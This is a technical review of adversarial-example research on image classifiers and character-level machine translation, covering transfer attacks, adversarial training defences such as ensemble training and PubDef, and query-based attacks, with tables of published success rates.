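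| Made on | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Inception-v4 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 95.6% | 96.8% | 69.1% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 92.0% | 91.8% | 71.6% | 86.5% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 87.6% | 96.4% | 61.0% | 83.1% |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 96.3% | 97.2% | 70.1% | 89.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 80.4% | 86.3% | 98.6% (itself) | 89.2% |

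Adversarial examples transfer better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. Examples made on ViT fooled Inception-v3 84.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% for examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on ViT. Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry with all seven attacks they tried on this pair of architectures. Their own attack succeeded 84.1% of the time from ViT to Inception-v3 and 56.7% in the other direction, and the weakest attack succeeded 66.6% and 20.4% of the time.

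The table suggests that these figures probably reflect how hard ViT is to fool, rather than an advantage of transformers as surrogates. An attacker targeting ResNet-50 does better with any of the four convolutional surrogates than with ViT. BERT showed a similar pattern among the text classifiers.

Adversarial examples can also transfer better between the two families than within one. Examples made on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, fooled the transformer Swin slightly more often than examples made on ViT, another transformer. ResNet-18 was a better surrogate for ResNet-50 than the deeper ResNet-101 was, so a surrogate that resembles its target is not always the best choice.

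### Ways to raise the transfer rate

Most methods for improving transfer stop the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely. The simplest adds momentum, so that each step follows a running total of the current and earlier gradients. This reinforces directions that recur across steps and partly cancels one-off fluctuations.

Wang and colleagues tested many refinements of this attack on ResNet-50. The table gives the success rates for a selection.

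| How the attacker made the examples | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum and four convolutional surrogates | 99.4% | 100.0% (also a surrogate) | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| Momentum and a changed gradient path | 96.2% | 96.9% | 41.4% | 65.3% |
| Momentum and shuffled, rotated image blocks | 99.0% | 96.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% |
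| A search for flat regions of the loss | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |

As in the two-scorer example, the attacker averages over several surrogate models, which keeps the directions they share. Here all four surrogates were convolutional, so averaging did not favour directions that also work on transformers.

Changing the gradient path alters how the attacker works back from the loss to the pixels, but not the surrogate's outputs. Many networks contain units whose output and gradient are both zero when their input is negative, so the attacker loses information about everything that feeds into those units. The method in the table replaces these cut-offs with smooth curves during the backward pass.

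Attacks that vary the input image work surprisingly well. At each step, the attacker distorts the image in several ways, such as by resizing it or shuffling blocks of it, and averages the resulting gradients. Liu and colleagues argue that distorting the image before passing it to the surrogate is like using a slightly different model, so one network can replace a group of them. The results in the table are consistent with this, since one surrogate with distorted images did better against both transformers than four surrogates without distortions.

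Using more copies generally helps, so methods that use different numbers of them are hard to compare. OPS, the best method of this kind in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, fooled ViT 90.6% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. When Liu and colleagues limited every method to 21 copies per step, OPS's best result against ViT was 72.9%, with ResNet-101 as the surrogate. The surrogates differ, but some of OPS's advantage in the benchmark may come from extra computation.

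In the two-scorer example, reaching B meant doing less damage to A. In the benchmark, success on ResNet-50 barely falls, probably because the budget is larger than the attack needs. A method that warps the image does lose some success on ResNet-50. Its examples fooled ResNet-50 92.6% of the time, but they fooled VGG-16, whose weights the attacker had never used, 98.7% of the time.

These figures count any wrong answer as a success. Making a second model give one particular wrong answer is much harder. One attack designed for this purpose worked every time on ResNet-50, but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. The strongest method that Wang and colleagues tested for this task learns the best mix of distortions, and it reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT.

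### The price in computation and visible change

A plain ten-step attack computes ten gradients per image. If it uses 21 distorted copies of the image at each step, it computes 210. Zhang and colleagues' attack samples 20 points per step and computes four gradients at each, for a total of 800 over ten steps. On Inception-v3, their attack took 2.43 seconds per image.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) alters a compressed version of the image instead of editing pixels directly. It uses two parts of the image generator Stable Diffusion: an encoder that compresses a photograph into a smaller set of numbers, and a decoder that turns those numbers back into a picture. The attack changes the numbers until the decoded picture fools the surrogate. The decoder tends to produce broad, smooth changes instead of fine-grained noise, which is often specific to one network.

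Examples made this way on ResNet-50 fooled ViT 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best of the seven other attacks that Shaar and colleagues tried. Each image took 38 seconds, compared with about two seconds for the next-best attack and about half a second for the fastest. Generating adversarial training examples from a million images, one at a time on a single graphics processor, would take about 440 days with the new attack and six days with the fastest one.

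The comparison is also uneven because the attacks change images by different amounts. The other pixel attacks obey the limit of 16, but the latent attack is only penalised for exceeding it. The image-quality scores that Shaar and colleagues report correspond to a typical change of about 20 levels per colour value, which is impossible under a strict limit of 16. Encoding and decoding a picture without any attack already changes it by about 13 levels. The attack's most impressive result was with VGG-16 as the surrogate, where it fooled ViT 93.7% of the time, but the typical change there was about 29 levels. Setting the nominal limit anywhere between 4 and 32 hardly affected the success rate, so the limit barely constrained the attack.

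Shaar and colleagues also asked eight people whether individual images looked original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of the unaltered photographs to be original, compared with 19.0% of the images from the latent attack and 11.5% and 19.2% of those from two attacks that edit pixels. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few participants, but the changes in most of these white-box examples were plainly visible. People could presumably still recognise what the pictures showed.

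The least noticeable examples came from DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and tries to preserve the picture's appearance. People mistook 57.0% of its images for originals. Its examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT only 29.4% of the time, and it took 68 seconds per image. Making the changes less visible can therefore reduce transfer and increase computing time.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

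*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested whether adversarially training a network changes how well adversarial examples made on it transfer to other models. The surrogates were four small architectures, three convolutional and one vision transformer, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The targets were eight larger architectures, also in both versions, and only one was a transformer.

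They trained adversarially with a variant of the usual method that needs less compute because a single backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation. The perturbation budget in training was 2/255, an eighth of the budget they later used to attack. They then made adversarial examples from 2,000 images on each surrogate.

The table gives the targets' average accuracy on these examples, calculated from the results for individual pairs. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

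| Surrogate and target | Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | Adversarially trained surrogate, ordinary target | Ordinary surrogate, adversarially trained target | Adversarially trained surrogate and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
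| Transformer to transformer | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced examples that transferred better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was transfer from the small ordinary transformer to the larger ordinary one. Ordinary surrogates also produced examples that transferred better between some closely related convolutional networks. Examples made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the larger DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for examples made on the adversarially trained version. When the surrogate and target are closely related, features specific to their design help the attack, and adversarial training may remove some of those features.

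Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are especially vulnerable to one another. Accuracy was lowest when both surrogate and target were adversarially trained, but these targets also started lower, at about 64% on unaltered images compared with 78% for ordinary targets. Examples from adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by about 51 percentage points in both groups. The groups differed more clearly on examples from ordinary surrogates, which lowered accuracy by about 45 points for ordinary targets and only 16 for adversarially trained ones. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had shown the same tendency.

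To explain the result, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected a network's answer. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that different networks share the larger features, so an attack on those features works against many networks.

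The two scorers show how this could work. If adversarial training made A ignore its second and third inputs, on which it disagrees with B, the best change against the new A would leave those inputs alone and lower B's score by 0.25. The change computed on the original A raised B's score by 0.15. The pixel maps are only illustrations, however, and Awad and colleagues did not remove the shared features to see whether transfer disappeared.

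### Architecture or training

A rough comparison from the same experiment shows that, for adversarially trained targets, an example's specificity depends far more on training than on architecture. Replacing an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one lowered the target's accuracy by 26 to 41 points, depending on the architectures. Choosing a surrogate from the target's own architecture family instead of the other family lowered it by 3 to 15 points.

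For ordinary targets, neither the surrogate's architecture nor its training clearly matters more. Against the ordinary transformer, an ordinary transformer surrogate did about 18 points more damage than the ordinary convolutional surrogates, but adversarially training the convolutional surrogates closed almost all of that gap. Against ordinary convolutional targets, architecture mattered more, making a difference of 12 to 14 points compared with 5 to 7 for training.

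An attacker with only convolutional networks can make up for much of the difference in architecture by training the surrogate differently. It is uncertain how far this holds for transformers in general, because Awad and colleagues used only one small transformer as a surrogate and a larger version of the same design as a target. Liu and colleagues' results for Swin suggest that the figures could have been quite different with another transformer.

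## Training ImageNet classifiers on examples made from other models

The owner of a classifier can also train it on adversarial examples made from other networks. Researchers tried this in 2017, after the form of white-box training that required the least compute had failed on ImageNet in a way that went unnoticed at first.

### How one-step training went wrong

One-step examples suit ImageNet because it has more than a million training images and each example takes only one extra gradient computation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used them to train an Inception-v3 network that withstood one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) later showed that an attacker without the weights was more dangerous than the earlier team had concluded. That team had expected little danger from such an attacker because multi-step examples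 rarely transferred between networks at the time.

A network can lower its loss on one-step examples by becoming robust, so that no permitted change to an image raises the loss much. It can also do this by curving its loss surface near each image, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction.

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, and brightening it by 16 would make the network wrong. If the loss dips slightly over the first level of brightening before it climbs, the gradient at the original image indicates that the attacker should darken the pixel. The one-step attack darkens it by 16 and the network classifies the altered image correctly, but it would still be wrong if the pixel were brightened by 16.

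Each update that bends the loss surface in this way weakens the next batch of examples, which lowers the training loss further. To the person training the model, the falling loss looks the same as growing robustness. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

Their measurements support this account. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could find on an ordinary Inception-v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The gradients had become less informative, even though their average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

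The adversarially trained Inception-v3 made more errors on adversarial examples from another model than on examples computed from its own weights. Its error rate was 22.0% on unaltered images, 26.6% on its own one-step examples, and 36.3% on examples made on an ordinary Inception-v4. As is usual, an ordinary Inception-v3 did worse on its own examples, with an error rate of 69.6%, compared with 43.8% on those from Inception-v4.

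Tramèr and colleagues exposed the hidden weakness by adding a random step to the attack. They moved each pixel by half the budget in a random direction, which takes the image out of the bent region, before computing the gradient. The error rate of the adversarially trained network rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better against this network than one that followed the gradient.

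### Adding examples from fixed networks

A network in training can weaken the adversarial examples made from its own weights, but it can't affect examples made on another network whose weights stay fixed. Ensemble adversarial training therefore uses both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half of the images in each batch with one-step examples. For each batch, they made these examples on a randomly chosen network, either the one in training or one of several networks that were already trained.

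They trained one Inception-v3 using adversarial examples from two fixed networks, another Inception-v3 and a 50-layer ResNet, and a second using examples from those two plus an Inception-ResNet-v2. They also trained an Inception-ResNet-v2 using examples from a fixed Inception-v3 and a fixed, ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2. They tested the trained models on examples made by running five attacks, with a perturbation budget of 16/256, on each of three networks not used in training and on all three combined. The last column of the table gives the error rate under the most damaging of these 20 transferred attacks.

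| Network and training | Error on unaltered images | Error on its own one-step examples | Error under the worst borrowed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3, own one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception-v3, own examples and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception-v3, own examples and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
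| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, own one-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, own examples and two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding examples made from other models to the training data lowered the error on attacks made from other models by about seven percentage points for both architectures, and slightly reduced clean accuracy. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped. It also meant training on fewer examples made from the network being trained, and the error on such examples rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from using examples whose strength does not depend on the network being trained, and that greater variety adds little.

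The networks remained about as vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks as they were after one-step training. Training also took longer. Inception-v3 took 280 passes over the data, compared with 187 for the earlier one-step version, although a trainer can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance.

In a 2017 competition, entrants attacked one another's classifiers without seeing the weights. The Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with this method came first among 70 defences in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy under attack and 97.9% on unaltered images. The organisers had chosen images that were easy to classify.

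Tramèr and colleagues also derived a theoretical bound on the error under future attacks borrowed from other models, but it holds only if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Newer attacks soon broke that condition. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that methods including momentum, image distortions and changed gradient paths had made examples transfer much better. The strongest attack at that point, from Wu and colleagues, cut the accuracy of Tramèr's best network to 22%, compared with 73% under the worst borrowed attack of 2017, which had almost the same perturbation budget.

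The note adds that ensemble training still gave some protection against the newer attacks, but that multi-step white-box training had superseded it even against black-box attackers. It also mentions Wong and colleagues' surprising finding that one-step training can rival multi-step training with random starting points, tuned step sizes and early stopping. The tuning matters, since when Tramèr and colleagues had tried random starts on handwritten digits, the network reached over 90% accuracy on the examples used in training but only 18.0% against a twenty-step attack.

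### Why a model's own examples can protect it against others

Training on multi-step attacks makes it harder for a network to appear robust when it isn't. The attack recomputes the gradient after each small step, so a bend in the loss surface close to the original image no longer determines the direction of the whole perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD, the multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used, as the standard benchmark for defences and a common choice for training.

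It may seem odd that examples fitted to one network should protect it against examples fitted to others. The explanation lies in the maximum that the attack looks for. With *S* again as the set of permitted changes, and δ′ as a borrowed perturbation within it,

$$L(\theta, x + \delta', y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

A borrowed perturbation is one of the perturbations in *S*, so it cannot produce a higher loss than the worst one in *S*. A network that resists the worst perturbation therefore resists every borrowed one of the same size, whichever model it came from. But a network can have a low loss on thousands of borrowed examples and still fail on other perturbations in *S* that no source model produced.

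Adversarial examples made from the network being trained are also varied. When Mądry and colleagues attacked one image from different random starting points, the runs ended at similar losses, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget. Training uses a new starting point each time it returns to an image, so it covers very different perturbations of that image.

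The attack only approximates this maximum, but the results still follow the expected order. On handwritten digits, a network trained on forty-step examples classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack. Its accuracy was at least 95.7% on examples from an independently trained copy and at least 95.4% on examples from a different architecture. The CIFAR-10 network described earlier showed the same order. These results apply only to changes within *S*. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply when the budget slightly exceeded the one used in training.

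Multi-step training needs much more computation than ordinary training, about eight times as much for the seven-step CIFAR-10 network. It also needs larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained on PGD examples gave the same answer for every image, even though they could learn the task from unaltered images.

### Training only against public models

A company that does not expect white-box attacks may be unwilling to accept the loss of clean accuracy. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed the defence in *PubDef* for that situation. They assume that the attacker can download any public model for the same task and run any known attack on it, but cannot train a surrogate or send the target many queries. The company keeps its own weights secret and relies on other measures, such as query limits, to stop the remaining attacks.

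PubDef trains a network on unaltered images and on PGD examples made in advance on a few public models. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a source model was trained mattered more than its architecture. For CIFAR-10, they therefore used an ordinary model, one trained to cope with corrupted images, one adversarially trained against perturbations with a limit on each pixel, and one adversarially trained against perturbations with a limit on their total size. They could not readily find public ImageNet models of the last type, so they used three sources for that dataset.

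The defence was tested on examples made by running 11 attacks on each of 24 public models, 264 combinations in all. The table gives each network's accuracy under the combination that lowered it most.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst borrowed attack | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, worst borrowed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
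| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef gave up almost no clean accuracy and did far better under attack, but the ImageNet comparison is probably unfair to white-box training. The white-box-trained network is a public ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues, and the attacker's 24 models include a ResNet-50 from the same work. If the two are the same network, the attacker was running a white-box attack on it. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists an accuracy of 34.96% for Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. That is very close to the 36.2% in the ImageNet comparison, which is consistent with a white-box attack.

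A company that privately trained a network on white-box examples would presumably do better than 36.2% against examples made from other models. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's list of models does not include the white-box-trained network, and PubDef still led by almost 20 points.

The protection extended well beyond the training examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% under the worst of the four attacks used in training and 88.6% under the worst of all 264. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. All 11 attacks use gradients and limit the change per pixel, so the new attacks were not very different from those used in training.

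PubDef's robustness depended heavily on the choice of source models. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the worst attack dropped from 88.6% to 83.4% without the ordinary model, and to 56.9% without the model trained for corrupted images. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under the worst attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples made from other models lie in a small part of the permitted space, so that a few of them represent the rest. Perturbations from adversarially trained models were somewhat alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.23. For ordinary models the figure was 0.04, so this can't be the whole explanation.

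Making the examples in advance also saves computation. If *T* is the time white-box training takes for one pass over the data, Sitawarin and colleagues give PubDef's total time for *N* passes as 16*T* + 0.2*NT*. For 50 passes, that is 26*T*, compared with 50*T* for white-box training. Making the examples accounts for 16*T*, so a second network trained on the same stored set would take 10*T*.

Under a white-box PGD attack with enough steps, PubDef's accuracy was 0%. It had learned to resist perturbations made from public models, but not others of the permitted size. An attacker who steals the weights could exploit this weakness directly, and one who trains a private surrogate might also get around the defence.

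### Newer borrowed attacks against white-box training

The attacks that undid much of ensemble training's gain have been less effective against multi-step white-box training. Djilani and colleagues tried 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Eleven succeeded more than 40% of the time on the ordinary network, and none reached 17% on the adversarially trained one.

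One of the strongest transfer attacks, LGV, continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate and makes examples that work on many of the resulting versions. Djilani and colleagues report that its success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended network to 2.17% against Salman and colleagues' 2020 defence, which trains a network on adversarial examples made from that same network. Djilani and colleagues' detailed results for that defence are slightly higher, between 2.27% and 2.92% depending on the network.

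These success rates count only answers that the attack changes, so they do not reflect the lower clean accuracy of white-box-trained networks, which PubDef was designed to avoid.

The low figures also depend on the attacker's choice of surrogate. LGV had used an ordinary one. When Djilani and colleagues ran the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates, success against adversarially trained targets rose by more than six percentage points on average. The GHOST method's success rate rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against a heavily defended transformer, though LGV did not gain consistently. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, adversarially trained surrogates lowered success by about 35 points on average.

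Awad and colleagues had found far greater damage to adversarially trained targets, but their attack budget was four times the one used here and eight times the one their targets were trained to resist.

White-box training can fail differently when a defender combines networks. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one to recover accuracy on clean images. It ranked second against AutoAttack among the defences they tested, but several attacks made on surrogate networks were more effective against it than against much simpler adversarially trained networks. They suspect that the ordinary network made it vulnerable, since most surrogates are ordinary networks too.

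Adversarial training can make a classifier easier to fool with examples made from other models. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and varied the architecture, the source of the photographs and the balance between the classes. In 20.53% of about 130,000 tests, an attack succeeded more often after adversarial training than before.

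This is less serious than it sounds because Marchiori and colleagues measured relative changes, so an attack whose success rises from 2% to 3% counts as a 50% deterioration. Almost three quarters of the failures involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time. Among attacks that had originally succeeded more than 40% of the time, failures were rare and averaged under 6%. Most failures occurred when the attacker's surrogate and the target had different architectures.

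In the same experiment, white-box examples that the trainer recomputed and strengthened during training protected best against strong attacks. Examples made from models with other architectures also did well. Rule-based changes such as blur, noise and inverted colours helped less against strong attacks but were more consistent against weak ones. None of the three noticeably lowered performance on unaltered images, whereas white-box training on ImageNet did. The difference may be because two-way classification is much easier.

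### Attackers who query the target

A query attack adapts to the target model, so a defence against examples made from other models may not stop it. The Square attack changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that lower the target's confidence in the right answer. Sitawarin and colleagues ran it with up to 1,000 queries per image. On ImageNet, the ordinary network kept 17.9% accuracy, PubDef 32.3% and the white-box-trained network 57.6%. On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept only 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for white-box training.

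Adding random noise to each input makes the target's scores less useful to such an attacker. With enough noise, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against these attacks and had 88.9% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% and 85.0% for white-box training. PubDef's lead in clean accuracy shrank from about eleven points to four once it also had to withstand queries.

Some services return only a label, which gives an attacker much less information. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how much adversarial training helps against attacks that use only the label. They divided the perturbation size needed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by the size needed to fool an ordinary one. For a white-box attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, the sizes were 3.618 and 0.209, a ratio of about 17. The ratio was lower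 for three label-only attacks, and it fell further with fewer queries.

They attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary. A label-only attacker finds a point where the label changes, probes around it to estimate which way the boundary faces, then uses this estimate to find a smaller perturbation. Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the image but also flattens it, which makes the estimate more accurate. GeoDA, which assumes a nearly flat boundary, did about as well as another attack, HopSkipJump, on the ordinary network, but needed much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained one.

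All three label-only attacks still needed larger changes to fool the trained network than the ordinary one, so a smaller gain does not mean that the trained network is easy to fool. With few queries, the attacks also made large changes to the ordinary network's images, which keeps the ratio low regardless of the defence.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that on ImageNet, HopSkipJump with 1,000 queries changed pixels by up to about 50 of 255 levels on average, whether the network was ordinary or white-box-trained. The attack did badly against both networks, so this result doesn't show that white-box training had no effect. On CIFAR-10, where images are much smaller and the attack works better, white-box training raised the necessary change from about 7 levels to 39, while PubDef raised it to only 12.

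Djilani and colleagues compared a score-based attack, Square, with a label-only attack, SignFlip, at a fixed budget of 4/255. Against Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, Square succeeded 16.05% of the time and SignFlip 4.29%. Against four much larger networks with more extensive adversarial training, Square succeeded at most 8.9% of the time and SignFlip at most 1.65%. White-box training may give less relative protection against label-only attacks, but these attacks are also weaker to begin with.

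Ordinary training settings can affect the two types of black-box attack in opposite ways. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained networks without adversarial examples and varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update. They then measured how often the network's answer stayed the same under a transfer attack with ten surrogates and under the Square attack with 500 queries.

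| Dataset and learning rate | Accuracy on unaltered images | Answers unchanged by the transfer attack | Answers unchanged by the Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| ImageNet, 0.002 | 56% | 21% | 23% |

A low learning rate tends to produce a more sharply curved loss surface. Zimmer and Karame argue that the network's gradients then differ more from those of typical surrogate models, so adversarial examples made from those models fail to fool it. The curvature also means that a smaller change to the input can fool the network, which helps an attacker who can search for that change with queries. A defence that appears to work against examples made from other models may therefore have made the network more vulnerable to query-based attacks.

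Adversarial training avoided this trade-off. Zimmer and Karame searched for settings that balance robustness to the two threats, and their best single CIFAR-10 network kept 51% of its answers under the transfer attack and 30% under Square. An adversarially trained network kept 69% and 68%, and its clean accuracy was one percentage point lower, but training it can take up to 40 hours on a GPU.

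## Machine translation trained on white-box, black-box and mixed noise

In a second 2018 study, Ebrahimi and colleagues extended HotFlip from classifiers to machine translation. They compared white-box and black-box edits as attacks and as training data, and tested each trained model on several kinds of altered text. They also trained one model on both kinds of edits together.

In their translator, a convolutional network turns the characters of each word into a list of numbers that represents the word, and recurrent networks read the sequence of words and produce the English translation. They trained the translator on transcripts of TED talks, using 235,000 sentences for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech. Each test set had about 1,100 sentences.

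They measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares the output with a human translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = b \, (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of runs of *n* words in the output that also occur in the human translation, and *b* lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If the human translation is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the cat sat on the mat", then five of the six words match, three of the five pairs, one of the four triples, and none of the three runs of four. A single sentence can easily score zero this way, so researchers pool the counts over a whole test set and usually multiply the result by 100. Good translations score well below 100 because a sentence can have many correct translations. Without adversarial training, the translator scored 37.54 on unaltered French, 31.81 on unaltered German and 26.44 on unaltered Czech.

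### Spoiling a translation or removing one word

Both attackers could replace, insert or delete a character, or swap two neighbouring ones. The white-box attacker ranked these edits by HotFlip's gradient estimate, and the black-box attacker chose them at random. Neither could turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. Changing the German "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, should change the translation, so a different output would not reveal an error.

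When the attacker aimed only to make the translation worse, it edited every word once. Replacing characters in the French text lowered BLEU to 4.27 when the replacements were chosen by gradient and to 6.98 when they were chosen at random, the largest gap in twelve comparisons. For German and Czech, swapping neighbouring letters at random did slightly more damage than choosing the swaps by gradient (4.74 against 4.94 for German, 5.82 against 6.05 for Czech).

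Using the gradient to choose edits helped little here, probably because editing every word almost destroys the translation anyway. Swaps also leave few options, since a five-letter word has only four pairs of neighbouring letters, whereas an attacker can replace each of its letters with any other character. The gradient also ranks edits imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and actual rise in loss across German test sentences.

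Removing one chosen word from the translation is harder. The attacker uses only the loss on that word and makes one edit at a time, recomputing the gradient after each, until up to 20% of the characters have changed.

| Source language | Characters changed, with gradients | Characters changed, at random | Queries, with gradients | Queries, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
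| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The query counts appear to be totals for the whole test set, since they average one or two per sentence for the white-box attack and five to eight for the black-box attack. Running times were comparable because the white-box attack also has to run backward passes and sort the gradients.

The character counts include every attack that removed the word, even if it ruined the rest of the sentence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues also required the rest of the translation to stay close to the original, the white-box attacker still succeeded far more often. However, the random attacker did not use the translator's responses to choose its next edit. A black-box attack that used them, as Charmer does with classifiers, would probably have narrowed the gap.

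How well random edits work depends on the attacker's aim. They are good enough for spoiling a translation, since many edits do that, but poor at removing one word and leaving the others alone, since few edits do. A precise error can also do more harm than gibberish. In 2017, Facebook's translation system mistook an Arabic word for another that differed by one character and rendered "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest.

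Both attackers succeeded less often at replacing a chosen word with a particular other word than at removing one, though the white-box attacker again did better than the random one. In one example, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the English translation. The success rate was less than a tenth as high when the new word had to be the one the translation model ranked hundredth instead of second.

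### Training on one kind of noise

The black-box training data came from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017). Belinkov and Bisk used three main kinds of noise. For human errors, they collected real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and replaced every word for which they had a misspelling. For keyboard typos, they replaced one letter in each word with a neighbouring key. For scrambled words, they shuffled all the letters of every word, so that "noise" might become "iones".

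Training on one kind of noise gave almost no protection against the others. A French model trained on scrambled words scored 39.73 on them but only 3.11 on keyboard typos, while one trained on keyboard typos scored 38.88 on those and 1.08 on scrambled words. Training on all three kinds of noise gave the best average, though scores on each kind were slightly lower than with training on that kind alone.

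The network's weights suggest why. After training on scrambled words, its convolutional filters weighted every position almost equally, so the network largely ignored letter order and relied on which letters were present. That works for scrambled words but not for typos, which change the letters themselves.

None of the models that Belinkov and Bisk trained only on artificial noise did well on human errors. By contrast, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial character noise significantly improved the translation of natural misspellings. The benefit did not seem to extend to the non-standard language of social media.

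### Combining white-box and black-box noise

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one model on random edits and another on white-box edits, using the same four operations in the same proportions, which came from collections of human errors. They trained a third on Belinkov and Bisk's three noises. They also trained a mixed model, using white-box edits for half of its adversarial examples and human errors and scrambled words for the other half. This mix combines different kinds of edit, whereas ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet had combined examples from several networks.

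The table gives BLEU scores for French. The white-box test edits are computed separately against each model.

| Training | Unaltered | Human errors | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Random edits | White-box edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 | 14.30 |
| Three black-box noises | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 | 25.20 |
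| Random edits (black-box) | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 | 22.92 |
| White-box edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 | 27.40 |
| White-box edits, human errors and scrambled words | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 | 32.30 |

The paper gives the ordinary model's average as 15.95, but its six scores average 14.30.

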